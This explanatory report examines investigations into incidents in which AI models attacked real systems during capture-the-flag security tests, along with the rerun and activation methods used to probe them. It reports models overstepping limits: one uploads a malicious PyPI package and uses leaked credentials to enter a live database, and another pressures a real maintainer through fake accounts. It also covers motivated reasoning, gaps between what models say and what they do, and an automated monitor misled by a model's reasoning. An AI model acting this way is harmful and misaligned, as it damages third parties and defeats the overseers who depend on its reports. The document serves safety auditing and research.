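Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret text. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error left the real internet open. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that it expected the fictional company to install. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Anthropic believes security firms were running all of them to scan new packages. One system exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model ran without the released product's safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

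The model kept calling its surroundings a simulation in its reasoning. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic took this to mean that Claude had probably attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. This implies that the model wouldn't have uploaded the package if it had thought the target was real, and the September assessment tests that counterfactual.

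### Weak and strong evidence of a real internet

The investigators cut the transcript at two points: action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. At each point, they edited what came just before and let the model continue for five turns. Another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems, so the reruns couldn't harm anyone. Some edits added signs that the system was real, such as details of a genuine security certificate, and others added signs that it was fake.

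| Measure | Unedited | Signs of a real system | Signs of a fake system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the target may be real (action 67) | about 11% | 88% | almost never |
| Model acts outside its sandbox, the isolated test area (action 67) | about 45% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Model admits possible real-world impact when asked afterward (both points) | 10% | 17% | 3% |

The edits greatly changed what the model wrote about its target but barely changed what it did. At action 58, too, the rate of acting outside the sandbox stayed between about 74% and 89% whatever the evidence. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed either way.

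In a stronger edit, the investigators added one line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service or a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, but in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

Someone who tried only the weaker edits would have concluded that the model's actions didn't depend on whether its target was real, while trying only the last edit would have suggested that the July explanation was right. Both results make sense if the model goes ahead as long as it can still maintain that the target might be simulated. Suppose it stops only when it puts the chance of a real target above 95%. Evidence that raises its estimate from 10% to 80% will change what it writes but not what it does, while a flat statement that the host is real will stop it.

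The flat statement might also have acted as a warning, regardless of what it said about the internet. The 22% of runs in which the model looked for a simulated route are evidence against this, because the model kept its goal and changed only the target. An equally blunt statement about something irrelevant would have been a better test, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

### Where the edit goes

In another experiment, the investigators inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should leave all others alone. They kept the wording the same and varied how many of the model's turns separated the message from the start of the rerun.

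| Turns since the reminder | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. The editing method may have added to this effect, because the turns after an earlier reminder appear to come from the original run, which had no reminder. The edited transcript therefore shows the model ignoring the reminder for three turns, although Mythos 5 usually stops as soon as it receives one. Patching has a similar problem, since combining parts of two natural states can produce a state that the model would never reach. The 40% may partly reflect how the model continues a transcript that it would rarely have produced itself.

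### The neutral prefill

The assessment's best control comes from a different incident. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its assigned target when the test environment shut the machine down. It searched for the target, decided that the internet it had reached was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It eventually recognized the company's name, declared the system out of scope, and stopped.

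To find out why the model stopped, the investigators reran it from that point for up to ten actions. In some reruns, they changed the company's name or other details so that they looked fictional. In others, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there.

| Edit | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictional | 0% |
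| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Prefill saying the situation is real | 100% |

A prefill adds a statement, but it also replaces whatever the model would have written first, which may have been a plan for the next attack. The neutral prefill replaces that opening without stating whether the target is real, and it raises the rate from 5.5% to 14%. The effect of stating that the situation is real is therefore better measured against the neutral prefill, as 100 − 14 = 86 percentage points, than against no prefill, as 94.5.

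Both comparisons lead to the same conclusion here, but with a milder edit they might not. Suppose a prefill that mentioned possible customers had raised the rate at which the model backs off to 16%. That would be almost three times the rate with the unedited transcript but almost the same as the rate with the neutral prefill, so the mention of customers itself would have made almost no difference. The wording of a neutral prefill is also a choice, like the choice of a blank image as a baseline, so using several would be safer.

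The 100% figure describes what the model does after its reasoning has stated that the situation is real, not how often it would reach that conclusion. When the investigators reran the period in which the model had weighed the evidence, it decided in 75% of runs that it was in a simulation.

The company's real name mattered, because the model never backed off when the details looked fictional. But even with the real name, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so a full explanation of why it stopped originally has to include chance. If each further block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. Anthropic points out that the decisions may be correlated instead, in which case the attack could have continued indefinitely.

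The investigators also edited the model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The lack of this option in the original instructions helps explain why the model kept looking for systems to attack at all. The contents of the target explain its choice of one system over another, which is a separate question.

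### A model that knew its target was real

Edits about realism would have revealed nothing useful about Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in a third incident. The company had almost the same name as the fictional one in the model's exercise. The investigators measured how often the model interacted with the company's system after different edits.

| Edit | Runs in which the model interacted with the system |
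|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| User message prohibiting access | 0% |

The model had already identified the company as real, so further evidence of this had little effect. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and edits that challenged the model's authorization had large effects. An investigator who reused the Mythos 5 edits without reading this transcript would have tested the wrong belief.

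### Asking the model about its actions

The investigators also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model uploaded the package, around action 1,400. The model condensed its earlier work into a summary twice, and after the second time, acknowledgments jumped to about 40%.

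The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the rate of acknowledgment rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. These answers can't all be accurate reports of one stable belief, so an investigator who asked only one question could have found support for very different accounts of what the model thought, depending on the question and when they asked it.

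The investigators then showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system, but the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for only 1%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the context biased how the model interpreted the evidence.

However, the comparison changes several things at once. The copies had to answer a direct question, while in the incident the model could ignore the issue, and did so 27% of the time. The copies also didn't see the original prompt, which had given the model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. These differences probably explain some of the gap but hardly all of it, since the model described 72% of the outputs as simulated. Showing the copies each output with the original prompt would have separated a reasonable expectation from a bias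 that developed later.

### Readings of activations

The resampling results don't show whether Mythos 5 doubted its own claims about a simulation. The investigators looked for signs of doubt with two tools. One was a natural-language autoencoder, the kind of tool tested in the CHIVE experiments. The other was the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text.

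| Reading | Rate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: template lens indicates words such as "perhaps" while the model calls the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5: autoencoder describes the environment as real while the model calls it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | none reported |
| Mythos 5: autoencoder describes rationalization in answers that deny harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | none reported |
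| Research model: autoencoder describes rationalization when the model says it would spare real targets but continues | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | no reliable signal in answers where it stops |

The first control is the most informative. Uncertain words appear at 8.2% of positions even in the matched text, so the 11.6% measured during the claims of simulation is only 3.4 percentage points above normal. Without that baseline, 11.6% could seem like strong evidence of hidden doubt. The 19% has no such baseline, and interpreting it would require knowing how often the autoencoder's output describes an environment as real when the model is working in an actual simulation.

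The last control may be weak. Anthropic doesn't say in how many answers the research model stopped. The question that produced the 210 answers produced only 15 others in which the model said it would spare a real target. If those 15 were the control, a signal with a true rate of 5% would be absent from all of them almost half the time.

Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 readings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. It warns that the autoencoder can produce unfounded descriptions. It also says the rationalization signal could be innocent, because a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarize an answer that argues for continuing. This caution is consistent with CHIVE's negative result for such tools.

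### A second incident, with graded edits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in its own tests, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

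In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this run for AISI, again with simulated tool replies. They edited the summary that the model writes when its context fills up. The model continues from this summary and no longer sees the earlier turns, so an edit can't clash with them the way the inserted reminder could. They wrote 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They added from 0 to 16 of these, in steps of two and in random combinations, and ran each model 25 times for each number of clarifications.

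When asked after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. As in the earlier experiments, its behavior didn't change along with its answers. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, although with so few runs the true rate of stopping could be as high as 11%. The number fell, to 3 of 25, only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

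The model's own summary had called real people "personas", which implies that they were part of the exercise, so the researchers first replaced such terms with neutral ones. Every run used the reworded version, including those in the "unedited" condition. The results show that the attack doesn't depend on the misleading words, but they don't show how much those words contributed to the original run.

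The apparent gap between the models' statements and actions also depends on what the researchers asked. When they asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes and attacked anyway. The gap was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5, when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more often as its attack went on. To test whether new evidence explained this, the researchers had another model judge what each of 25 runs had turned up. The new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favoring whatever conclusion allowed it to continue.

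Both investigations rely on simulated reruns, which is a weakness because a model that calls its surroundings fake is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of runs whether its tool results were simulated, so the problem is probably smaller for that model.

### The revised conclusion

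In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It now attributes the Mythos 5 incident to recklessness in pursuing the task and to reasoning biased toward evidence that justified the model's actions. It says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The edits show that the model didn't need to be confident it was in a simulation to continue, since it often continued after writing that the target might be real. They offer less support for the revision's claim that the model privately knew the truth. That claim rests on the inconsistent answers and the weak activation readings.

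Simply reading the transcript had failed in July, and an automated monitor failed in much the same way. It flagged about 1% of actions when the Mythos 5 transcript included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as if nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic's staff chose the points, edits and grading rules for these experiments, and the company has an interest in the result. AISI's study is a partial check, although the two groups shared their findings as they worked. On July 28, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth.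 Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

### A procedure for auditing one output

The same approach can be used for any single output, whether it is an agent's action or the answer to a medical question.

1. Save the exact record, including the prompt, tool results, model version, settings and full reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning aren't enough. In 15% to 45% of AISI's reruns, depending on the model, the summary contained a refusal to continue, which the researchers attribute to the separate model that writes the summaries. A reader could easily have credited the acting model with an objection it never made.
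2. Write down the contrast and the measure before testing. "Why upload the package rather than stop?" and "Why use the real site rather than a simulated one?" are different questions. The measure matters too. At action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of unedited reruns when the investigators graded the next turn, but it acted outside the sandbox in only about 45% when they looked for such actions over five turns.
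3. Ask someone to predict the effect of each edit from the transcript alone, once with the model's reasoning and once without it. If a tool or a circuit can't improve on these predictions, it hasn't added to the explanation. If the two sets of predictions differ, the model's own account may be misleading the reader.
4. Rerun the model without edits to see whether the output is typical. An action that recurs in 5% of reruns needs a different explanation from one that recurs in 95%.
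5. Grade the edits from weak to strong, for example from a hint that a system is real to a plain statement, and then to an explicit prohibition. Put the same edit in several places. The strength at which behavior changes is more informative than the result of any single edit.
6. Pair each edit with neutral ones of similar length, in the same place and from the same apparent source. A user message about scope needs a user message about something else as its control, since any interruption might make the model reconsider.
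7. Run each version often enough. With 30 reruns per version and rates near 50%, differences of up to about 25 percentage points can easily be due to chance. With 200 reruns, the figure is about 10.
8. With access to the model's internals, vary the counterfactual prompt and the replacement value. Start with several counterfactual prompts of one kind, such as the sarcoidosis question with five other diseases, and use both the activations from those prompts and an average. Then try another kind, such as swapped option letters. If an attention head ranks highly for all five diseases but not for swapped letters, report it as part of how the disease affects the answer, not as part of how the model chooses a letter.
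9. Report the rate for every version, including the edits that did nothing, and list the components that persisted along with the comparisons under which they did. For input attributions, the ten-item checklist covers most of the remaining details.
10. Say which neighborhoods nobody tried.

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access.

| Task | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Read the transcript and predict the effects of edits | the complete log, with unsummarized reasoning |
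| Edit the prompt and rerun from the start | the same model version, tools and settings |
| Restart partway through, or prefill the reasoning | the exact log and control over everything the model sees |
| Read or patch activations, find circuits, build attribution graphs | the weights, or a developer willing to run the experiments |

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can do the first task. The others are harder for outsiders. Anthropic ran three of its current safeguards on transcripts from the three main incidents, and all three safeguards triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. An ordinary customer who tried to replay the incident on a protected model would therefore probably be blocked before getting past the instructions. An auditor who can only collect a company's decisions and explanations faces the sampling limits that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved.

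The last step also applies to Anthropic's investigation. Anthropic acknowledges that its reruns started partway through the transcript, so the model may have been continuing harmful behavior already under way. None of the Mythos 5 edits reported in the assessment removes the prompt's false statement that the model had no internet access. Removing it is an obvious comparison to test, because the statement gave the model a reason to treat everything it reached as simulated.
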